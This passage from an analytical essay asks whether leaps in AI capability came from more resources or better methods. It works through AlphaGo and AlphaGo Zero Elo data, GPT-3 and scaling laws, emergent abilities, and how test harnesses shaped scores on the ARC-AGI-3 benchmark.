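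Few people worked on these programs. Grace lists nine written by individuals or pairs and five by university groups. The programs also ran on modest hardware. Crazy Stone, the strongest rival DeepMind tested, used 32 ordinary processors (CPUs), and its competitor Zen used eight. Grace estimates that each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels, and that hardware accounted for about half of all progress.

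Elo is a rating of playing strength in which the gap between two players predicts how often each wins. If the stronger player wins a share p of the games, then

gap = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

Two players who each win half their games against each other have equal Elo ratings, and a player who wins 65% is 108 points ahead. In DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), a gap of 230 points is roughly one amateur rank, or one stone. Christiano puts the old trend at about 200 points a year. Earlier progress therefore added 200 to 230 points a year.

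### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation. From 2006 the strongest programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search. They played many quick, partly random games (rollouts) from a position to the end and spent more time on the moves that won most often. Silver and colleagues call this the previous major breakthrough in computer Go. It falls within Grace's three decades, so the trend of one stone a year already includes one big invention.

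AlphaGo kept the search and added two neural networks. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, which it learned from the moves of strong human players. The value network estimates from the position alone which side will win. Each round of the search has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of that move so far. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it.
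2. On reaching a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout.
3. It then updates Q and N for every move along the path.

When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. The policy network steers the search away from bad moves, and the value network reduces the need to play every sequence of moves to the end of the game. A single estimate from the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts in which a strong network chose every move, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

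### More machines at the board

For the match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs (graphics chips, which are well suited to neural networks). Silver and colleagues also tested the same program on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The match version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a gap of about 210 Elo. It had 22 times as many GPUs, or about 4.5 doublings, so each doubling added about 47 points. The extra hardware added about as much strength as one year of progress at the old rate.

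The true win rate is plausibly between 70% and 82%, which corresponds to a gap of 147 to 263 points. The ratings DeepMind fitted to all the games give a gap of 250 points. None of these figures changes the conclusion much.

DeepMind also measured a wider range of set-ups, with two seconds of thinking time per move. A search thread is one of several searches that run in parallel.

| Set-up | Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
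|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
| One machine | 2 | 48 | 8 | 2,393 |
| One machine | 4 | 48 | 8 | 2,564 |
| One machine | 8 | 48 | 8 | 2,665 |
| One machine | 16 | 48 | 8 | 2,778 |
| One machine | 32 | 48 | 8 | 2,867 |
| One machine | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| One machine | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| One machine | 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| One machine | 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| Many machines | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
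| Many machines | 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| Many machines | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Many machines | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Increasing AlphaGo's hardware from 8 GPUs to 280 added 278 Elo points, or 54 per doubling. Going from one GPU to two added 557 points, which is more than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

Just before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the one-GPU version would rank "only slightly higher" than Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no higher than the newest experimental Zen. The famous chart showing AlphaGo far ahead of its rivals used the eight-GPU version. Brundage concluded that nobody knew how much stronger AlphaGo was than earlier programs on equivalent hardware.

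The comparison is less damaging to AlphaGo than it looks. The one-GPU version had a rating of 2,181 and Crazy Stone had 1,929. That gap of 252 points implies that AlphaGo would win 81% of the games, and it is worth more than a year of the old progress. One GPU also seems to have been an unusually poor set-up, perhaps because both networks had to share the chip. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about four years. (The programs had different amounts of thinking time in the two sets of tests, so these gaps are approximate.)

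Brundage also wanted to see Crazy Stone, which did not use GPUs, on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. By a rough estimate from Grace's figures, going from 32 CPUs to 1,202 would add about 520 points (5.2 doublings at 100 points each). The real gain would probably be smaller, since returns diminish and programs make poorer use of computers that do not share memory. The match version of AlphaGo was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, so the extra CPUs would have closed less than half of that gap.

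### What the networks added

Silver and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaGo and rated the remainder on the same machine, with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs:

| Parts in use | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without any search | 1,517 |
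| Rollouts only | 1,457 |

Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, and removing the policy network lowered it by 813. Without either network, AlphaGo was 1,433 points weaker and well below Crazy Stone, even though Crazy Stone had fewer CPUs. AlphaGo's GPUs were idle in that version, because only the networks ran on them. By comparison, moving the complete program from one machine to the match cluster added 250 points.

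These figures somewhat exaggerate the advantage over earlier methods, because DeepMind's rollouts used less hand-written Go knowledge than the best rival programs did. The last row therefore understates what conventional search could do, and Crazy Stone is a fairer comparison. Running on one machine, the complete AlphaGo was 961 points stronger than Crazy Stone and won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even after giving it four handicap stones.

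### Training, data and people

Training AlphaGo's networks took computation beyond the hardware it used to play. The policy network trained on 50 GPUs for about three weeks on human games and another day on games against itself. The value network trained for a further week on 50 GPUs. Together that is 1,450 GPU-days, or about four years on one GPU. The total excludes failed experiments and the computers that generated some 30 million practice games for the value network.

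This was a large budget by the standards of computer Go, but others had many GPUs too, and that evidently wasn't enough to match AlphaGo. According to Brundage, one or two people at Facebook had built a program called darkfmcts3 that used neural networks and ran on up to 64 GPUs. It had gained two or three amateur ranks within a few months and held a solid 5 dan. Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan, and AlphaGo could give it a four-stone handicap.

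DeepMind trained its policy network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 human games it had collected from an online Go server. Brundage suspected that this dataset also helped, though he had not compared it with the data used for other programs. The network predicted the human player's move in 57% of test positions, compared with 44% for the best earlier network from another group.

AlphaGo also had an unusually large team. Brundage counts 15 to 20 people, more than on any earlier Go program he knew of, and several had years of experience in computer Go. He argues that when many of the best people in a field work on one problem, observers should expect progress and be less impressed by it.

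Brundage proposed comparing AlphaGo with an *input-adjusted trend*, the progress one would expect after allowing for changes in hardware, data and effort. He thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the ordinary trend, but he could not tell whether it was ahead of the adjusted one. Almost nobody was modelling such trends. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated from the record of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Progress then slowed until neural networks revived it. Some of AlphaGo's lead in 2015 therefore only returned progress to the earlier trend, which would not be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure.

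In a 2017 blog post that builds on Brundage's analysis, Constantin notes that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware produced only linear or slower growth in its Elo. She concludes that deep learning had not clearly beaten the trend in strategy games. But the slope of AlphaGo's own hardware curve cannot show whether it had, because a better method can raise Elo at every level of hardware without making the curve steeper. With equal CPUs, AlphaGo's Elo was already far above that of older programs once it had two GPUs.

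### AlphaGo Zero needed less hardware to play and more to train

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, makes the hardware used during games an even weaker explanation for the gains in playing strength. It started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It used one neural network instead of two and no rollouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it won 100 games to 0 against the same version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

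That was after three days of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and became the strongest of the series:

| Program | Hardware at play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 2015 version | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
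| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network played the move it gave the highest probability and had a rating of 3,055, almost as high as AlphaGo Fan's with full search on 176 GPUs.

A better design accounts for a large part of the gain. DeepMind trained old and new network designs on the same set of games and combined each with the same search. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition, added over 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks added around another 600, partly because one network takes less computation than two. Together, these two changes matched roughly six years of progress at the earlier rate, without any new data or machines.

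But the games in that experiment came from AlphaGo Zero's own training, which took a great deal of computation. The 40-day version played 29 million games against itself, spending about 0.4 seconds on 1,600 simulations before each move. If a game lasts 150 moves, one machine would need about 55 years to play them all at that speed. Another 64 GPUs updated the network during the same period. For comparison, the training runs that DeepMind reported for the first AlphaGo add up to about four years on one GPU. A machine that can search this fast does far more work per second than a single GPU, so the real increase was larger than a direct comparison of these figures would show.

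DeepMind had thus moved most of the spending from the match to training, which developers pay for once and which benefits every later game. Counting only the machines used during a game would make AlphaGo Zero look 12 times cheaper than AlphaGo Lee.

AlphaGo Zero also largely answers Brundage's question about human data by showing that human games were dispensable. AlphaGo Master had the same kind of network and search but began with human games and some hand-made features, and it ended up 327 points weaker. AlphaGo Zero used computing power to generate its own data, playing 29 million practice games, about 180 times as many as DeepMind had collected from people.

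### How far ahead of the trend

Christiano's estimate concerns this later system. He calls it AlphaZero, the name of the successor that also learned chess, but the chart he cites is from the AlphaGo Zero paper. He first measured progress in stones, putting the programs of 2012 at 4 or 5 dan and the AlphaGo of 2015 four or five stones above them, with one stone due to its extra hardware. The rest roughly matched the trend of one stone a year over three to four years. The best later version was about eight stones stronger than the 2015 AlphaGo, and he guessed that it was five or six years ahead of the trend.

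He then repeated the calculation in Elo and arrived at a larger number:

- The later system was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, which is 16 years of progress at 200 points a year.
- Five years had passed, so it was 11 years early.
- Better hardware at play explained at least two of those years, and ratings from a program's games against its own relatives tend to exaggerate gaps at the top.

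This gave him an estimate of seven to nine years. In a later addition, he gave ten as his overall best guess. Ten years would be just enough to make AlphaGo Zero a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure.

The starting point may make this estimate slightly low. The 3,200-point gap is close to the one between AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone, but DeepMind had tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. If two years had passed instead of five, the lead before deductions would be about 14 years.

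Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance very abruptly, objected to measuring progress in stones. He asked what a chart of chess progress would look like if the unit were a one-pawn handicap. He argued that near the top level of play, a small handicap might correspond to a huge difference in winning chances, and someone looking back could pick the unit that made the leap seem predictable. Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the chart of the old trend predated AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the clarification.

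Real handicaps offer another check. At a Go summit in China in 2017, Okun reported a talk in which David Silver of DeepMind gave the handicaps between successive versions. AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to programs such as Crazy Stone, AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three, and AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. If one simply adds these up, the total is ten stones in less than two years. Converting the Elo ratings at 230 points per stone gives almost 13. Yudkowsky was therefore right that stones make the leap look smaller, but it remains about eight years ahead of the old trend. (Silver warned that these handicaps may not carry over to games against people.)

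### Why nobody else had done it

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, treats the program as evidence for his side of an older argument with the economist Robin Hanson. ("Foom" is a nickname for a sudden, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability.) Within two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky attributes this to DeepMind improving and simplifying the architecture and stresses that no AI had to improve itself. He had not predicted AlphaGo and says he would have lost money betting against such fast gains.

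Yudkowsky's account gives too little weight to the 29 million practice games, but he does consider why other companies could not simply build their own AlphaGo Zero. One possible reason he gives is that Google had chips that were not generally available, and another is that DeepMind had a concentration of people who knew how to make existing ideas work. The chips are a resource, but that kind of talent is difficult to classify. He leaves open which of the two mattered more.

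Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes an argument that AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength with only a small amount of new technology, because most of its ingredients, including its basic mathematical operations, were old. How much of a program is new may therefore be a poor guide to how much better it will be than earlier programs. DeepMind's tests support this, since merging two networks into one is a small design change but produced about three years' worth of progress. Hanson accepts that a single innovation can make a big difference to one product, but says such large steps are rare and most value comes from many small ones.

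Christiano explains the jump by saying that Go had attracted little effort, which left a lot of room for a newcomer. The small teams and small computers in Grace's survey fit this explanation. But in a neglected field, a newcomer can make progress with untried ideas as well as with more hardware. Residual networks, for instance, came from image recognition. Low investment can explain why a jump was possible, but it doesn't show that the jump came from more of the same inputs.

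### How much was resources and how much was method

The hardware used during games accounts for about a fifth to two-fifths of the 2015 AlphaGo's 1,211-point lead over Crazy Stone. The lower figure is based on the 250 points that AlphaGo gained from its cluster, and the higher one on the 520 points that Crazy Stone might have gained from the same number of CPUs. The remaining points, at least 690, came from the networks and the training and people they required. If calling AlphaGo a resource discontinuity means that DeepMind ran the existing kind of program on more computers, the claim is wrong.

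AlphaGo Zero is a mixed case under the two-question test. Older network designs fell about 1,200 points short even with AlphaGo Zero's training games, so the new resources would not have been enough for the old method. The new method would not have reached the same strength on an old budget either, because it depended on tens of millions of practice games. DeepMind's published tests don't show how strong AlphaGo Zero would have become with the first AlphaGo's training budget, so nobody can divide its ten-year lead precisely between the two causes. Christiano's two-year deduction covers only the hardware used during play.

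Grace's estimates suggest that the leap was not entirely a return on investment, because DeepMind's inventions exceeded what its staff would normally produce. If software contributed half of one stone a year, the entire field was gaining about 100 Elo annually from better methods. The first AlphaGo's remaining 690 points equal about seven years of that progress. Grace's list of fourteen projects suggests that the field may have had as many people as DeepMind's team of 15 to 20, although nobody knows how many hours they worked, and they were competing with one another. To produce those 690 points, DeepMind's team would have had to be several times as productive as that scattered group. Some of that advantage probably came from working together with ample computing power, which money can buy. The rest came from a method that worked far better than its predecessors.

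## Language models trained along scaling laws

Large language models allow a cleaner comparison than Go programs because developers have trained nearly the same design at many sizes and recorded how much each increase in compute improved it. Scaling laws summarise those records, and they also gave developers a reason to spend more by letting them estimate the result of a large training run before paying for it.

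### From a budget to a forecast

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they divided the compute sensibly between model size and data, the loss fell as a power of compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations a second. C₀ is a constant of about 310 million petaflop/s-days. A model with loss L has a perplexity of e^L, which means its uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among e^L equally likely tokens.

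Suppose computing costs a dollar per 10^17 operations. A budget of $864 then pays for one petaflop/s-day, and the formula gives a loss of 2.66, which is a perplexity of about 14. With a hundred times the budget, $86,400, the loss changes by this factor:

100^(−0.050) = 0.79

The loss therefore falls by 21%, to 2.11, and the perplexity to about 8. A hundredfold increase has the same proportional effect from any starting point. The returns diminish quickly in absolute terms, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and a developer who wanted to halve the loss would need 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. (The 35% reduction that follows from Gundlach and colleagues' exponent applies only to the part of the loss that training can remove. Kaplan and colleagues' formula covers the whole loss and has no floor.)

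Kaplan and colleagues chose the exponent and the constant to fit their training runs. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The compute figures were partly estimates, because the researchers adjusted them for the inefficient batch size they had used in training. Anything beyond those runs is extrapolation, and the researchers had no theory for judging how far to trust it.

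"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" says that its formula must eventually fail. The formula lets the loss fall towards zero, which is impossible because some of any text is unpredictable. At roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, it also contradicts the paper's separate law for how much a model can learn from a limited amount of data, though the paper says these numbers could be ten times too high or too low. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced a few months later, used more than a third of that compute.

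### How far ahead of the trend GPT-3 was

OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly to test the extrapolation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. "GPT-3" usually means the largest, which took about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest. The power law held for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

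To see whether GPT-3 jumped ahead of the trend in model size, one can apply AI Impacts' method to the record-holders before it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion in February 2020, so the record had grown 11.3-fold in a year. About four months later, GPT-3 was 10.3 times larger again. At the earlier pace, that increase would have taken

ln(10.3) / ln(11.3) = 0.96 years,

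or eleven and a half months. GPT-3 was therefore some seven or eight months early. If the trend starts with OpenAI's first GPT, which had about 100 million parameters in June 2018, the record had been growing more than twentyfold a year and the lead shrinks to about five months.

Brown and colleagues' list of training compute figures omits GPT-2 and Turing-NLG, so a comparison of compute has to use other models. The list includes two from Google, BERT-Large (October 2018) and T5-11B (October 2019). Compute grew 62-fold between them, from 5.33 × 10^20 to 3.30 × 10^22 operations. About seven months after T5-11B, GPT-3 used 3.14 × 10^23 operations, 9.5 times as many. At the earlier pace, compute would have reached that level in six and a half months.

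| Measure | Earlier models | Growth in the year before | GPT-3's increase | Months since the last model | GPT-3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | GPT-2, Turing-NLG | 11.3-fold | 10.3-fold | 4 | 7 to 8 months |
| Training compute | BERT-Large, T5-11B | 62-fold | 9.5-fold | 7 | None |

A trend based on only two models is unreliable. The compute used in the largest training runs of any kind grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about eightfold a year, and against that slower trend GPT-3's compute would be six months early. But no reasonable choice of trend would make it close to ten years early, the threshold AI Impacts sets for a moderate discontinuity.

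The two measures differ partly because OpenAI had changed how it divided compute between model size and training text. T5-11B processed a trillion tokens during training, more than three times as many as GPT-3. Brown and colleagues followed Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation to train much larger models on far less text than was usual. Some of GPT-3's lead in size therefore comes from dividing compute differently rather than using more of it.

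That recommendation also improved on the usual training method. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that training a larger model and stopping early would take 65% less compute to reach the same loss than training a smaller one until it had almost stopped improving. If they were right, this was nearly a threefold gain in efficiency, or about a year of algorithmic progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Later researchers corrected the advice because it gave large models too little text.

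### Whether following a law rules out a jump

Better methods contributed relatively little to GPT-3. OpenAI changed GPT-2's design only by giving some layers a pattern of connections that needs less computation, and it filtered the training text more carefully. GPT-2's design would very likely have come close to GPT-3's results with GPT-3's budget. GPT-2 mostly could not do new tasks from a few examples, according to Stanford's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Participants at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. By the two-question test, if GPT-3 was a discontinuity at all, it was mainly a resource discontinuity.

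Shah and Kokotajlo's exchange began with Sempere's suggestion that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. Shah disagreed because OpenAI's researchers had noticed that language models followed a scaling law, tested whether it would continue to hold, and found that it did. He considered this close to a textbook case of continuous progress by the usual metrics, such as perplexity.

Another participant objected that the answer depended on how far and how quickly GPT-3 had lowered the best perplexity anyone had achieved, and that neither the accuracy of the scaling law nor the researchers' expectations could settle the matter.

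The objection is correct under AI Impacts' definition, which compares a record with its past trend. A scaling law relates loss to compute, not to time. If a government suddenly spent a million times as much as anyone before it, the loss would halve as the formula predicts, but the record would still jump far ahead of its trend.

Published perplexity records do not settle the question either. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. The previous best for a model not trained on that collection was GPT-2's 35.8, fifteen months earlier. The improvement is large, but one earlier record is not enough to establish a trend for comparison.

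Shah acknowledged that he had not worked out all the numbers. His main point was that if progress along a known scaling law jumps, the jump must come from investment, which forecasters can model separately. He guessed that GPT-3 had not involved a jump in investment, and that there had probably been none in 2018 or 2019 either. The compute figures above support him on GPT-3, but the 62-fold growth between BERT-Large and T5-11B leaves more doubt about 2018 and 2019.

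Kokotajlo replied that perplexity was only one of many metrics that might matter. A model could stay on trend in perplexity and still jump in its ability to reason or write code. He doubted that GPT-3 had made a strategically important jump of this kind, but another model still could.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

GPT-3's scores did jump on some tests. One was LAMBADA, in which a model reads a passage and predicts its last word. Turing-NLG had about twice as many parameters as Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model of 2019 but beat its record by only 1.5 percentage points, scoring 68.0%. Some researchers concluded that continuing to enlarge models was not the way to make progress. GPT-3 was 3.4 doublings larger than Turing-NLG, so at 1.5 points per doubling it would have gained about 5 points. It gained 8 points without worked examples in its prompt and 18 points, reaching 86.4%, with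 them.

The two earlier records were about five months apart and imply a rate of 3.6 points a year. GPT-3 was about two years ahead of that trend without examples and almost five years ahead with them. A trend based on two closely spaced points is too weak for AI Impacts to call these leads robust, but they are much longer than GPT-3's lead of seven or eight months in model size.

More than half of the 18 points came from a change in how OpenAI presented the test. The examples turned each passage into a fill-in-the-blank exercise, which made it clear that the answer was a single word. This format helped only models large enough to follow it. It raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20%.

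Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated that steady improvement in loss could hide abrupt changes in ability. They compared it to economic growth, which looks smooth overall even though particular technologies appear along the way. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They say nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

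Many of these cases may be threshold effects, like the ten-step calculation described earlier. In a hypothetical test that connects the effect to compute, each question has a ten-token answer, a model gets credit only if every token is right, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss on those tokens. A model with loss L gives each correct token probability e^(−L), so it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−10L).

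| Relative compute | Loss per token | Chance of one correct token | Chance of a fully correct answer | Expected score out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 61% | 0.7% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 8% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 29% | 57 |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 | 94% | 54% | 107 |

A forecaster who tracked the probability of each token would see steady improvement, even though the scores of the first two models alone, 0 and 1, could easily lead them to conclude that the ability was out of reach.

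In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted many of the supposed jumps in model ability with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. They accepted that some jumps might be real. Their point was that a change that looks unpredictable on one metric may be easy to predict on another. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that they were not telling researchers to give up all-or-nothing metrics, which often measure what users care about, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

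GPT-3 removed stray symbols from a scrambled word 67% of the time, but correctly spelled out a reversed word only 0.4% of the time. The second score is uninformative because it does not show whether GPT-3 was close to being able to do the task or nowhere near it.

Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training, using two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its probabilities. All three metrics began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. They therefore propose defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model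 size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also reports discontinuous behaviour with continuous measurements.

If an ability appears at a known loss, a scaling law can convert that loss into a budget. Turning Kaplan and colleagues' formula round gives

C = C₀ / L^20

Because of the twentieth power, a small error in the loss threshold greatly changes the compute required. If the true threshold is 5% lower than a forecaster thinks, the model needs 2.8 times as much compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, the ability would arrive about eight months later than forecast. That error is tolerable for most purposes, but the forecaster must first know roughly where the threshold is, and models that have not reached it may show no sign that it exists. A scaling law therefore predicts a model's loss from its compute well, but predicts much less reliably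 which tasks a model with that loss will be able to do for the first time.

### ARC-AGI-3

One benchmark shows how fast scores can change. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and even the aim. The foundation included a game only if at least two people had solved it on first sight.

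When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6 (a figure from ARC Prize's April revision). Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model on 24 July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September and calls the model a "noticeable step-function change" in what frontier AI can do. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, stayed near its trend over these months.

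Part of the contrast comes from the way the foundation scores the games, which makes a steady reduction in wasted moves look like a sudden jump. For each level a model finishes, the foundation divides the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the model took, then squares the result. A cap limits the credit for beating the human. A model that finishes every level in four times as many moves as the human scores 6%. If it halves its moves, it scores 25%, and if it halves them again, it scores 100%.

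A level's score also drops abruptly from about 4% to zero at the move limit, because the foundation stops a model that has used five times the typical human number of moves. Later levels count for more, and a model can reach them only by finishing the earlier ones.

ARC Prize found that once a model had worked out the rules of a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to solve the games long before they could do so efficiently. If this finding is right, even gradual progress in working out rules would move whole games from almost no credit to almost full credit.

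Whether progress sped up in the summer depends on the scale used. In percentage points, the best score rose by about 7 a month from March to late July and by about 24 a month after that. In log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), it rose by 1.1 a month in the first period and 1.0 in the second. Log odds suit a score that cannot pass 100%, and they also underlie Elo ratings. Three scores are too few to establish which scale is right. AI Impacts' method also cannot convert the rise into a number of years, because the benchmark was new and had no earlier trend.

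### The same model under two sets of conditions

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember between them. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features the developer designed for its own model. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, and the table gives the scores and the costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

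| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

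The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. Many news reports, including one of TNW's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different tests. Sol scored so low partly because the Standard harness discarded its reasoning after every move. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that Sol would beat Opus 5's 30.2% if it could keep that reasoning and condense its history.

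The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is a fairer comparison, though the conditions changed slightly too. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new standard prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. The earliest scores might be a little higher under the new prompt.

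Even the March models could do more than their scores suggested. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% unaided and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke built. In another, it scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation concludes that the model could perceive and play such games if people supplied the right strategy, but that this help did not carry over to unfamiliar games.

### What remains unknown about the cause

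The gain from the harness is the only part of Astra's result with a clear cause. With the same trained model, the harness raised the score by 36 points and made the run at maximum effort a third cheaper. This gain is therefore technical, although the harness may need a strong model to work so well, as the fill-in-the-blank format did in GPT-3's case.

The rise on the Standard harness is much harder to explain. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, but that describes how the model played, not what its developer changed in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to years of research and "big bets" on pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) and alignment, but gives no compute figure. For GPT-3, OpenAI published the compute of eight models of nearly the same design, so outsiders could check whether the largest one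 lay on the curve. Without comparable figures for Astra, nobody outside the company can tell whether an older method would have reached 62.7% with Astra's compute, or Astra's method with an older model's compute.

Training data could be a third explanation. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers trained their models, perhaps unintentionally, on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier benchmarks. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 used those puzzles' numbering of colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones, but a developer could still generate practice games of the same general kind. That would be mostly an investment, since someone has to pay to produce and check the games, and it might raise the ARC-AGI-3 score without raising other scores much.

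The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) takes score gaps on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, as a sign that progress reflects spending on computation as much as better design. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, while the best entry in a contest with tight limits on computing scored 24%. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the two systems differed in training data and methods as well as budgets. A convincing test would hold the method fixed and vary only the compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

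## Jumps that begin with a technical insight

Researchers can also do the opposite and hold compute fixed while changing the method. If they plot capability against the logarithm of training compute, each method gives a rising line. A new insight can shift the line to the left, so that every level of capability takes, say, a third of the compute. It can make the line steeper, so that the reduction in compute is greater for larger training runs. It can also give developers a new use for compute, which the graph doesn't show.

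### What an insight does to the curve

Most of the changes developers have made to the transformer since 2017 seem to save about the same share of compute at every model size. Gundlach and colleagues undid four of them, including a change to how the model tracks word order, and trained the old and new versions at several sizes. As compute increased, the loss fell at almost the same rate in both. Most single changes saved less than half the compute, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold saving at small scale, but the combined changes achieved only 7.9-fold.

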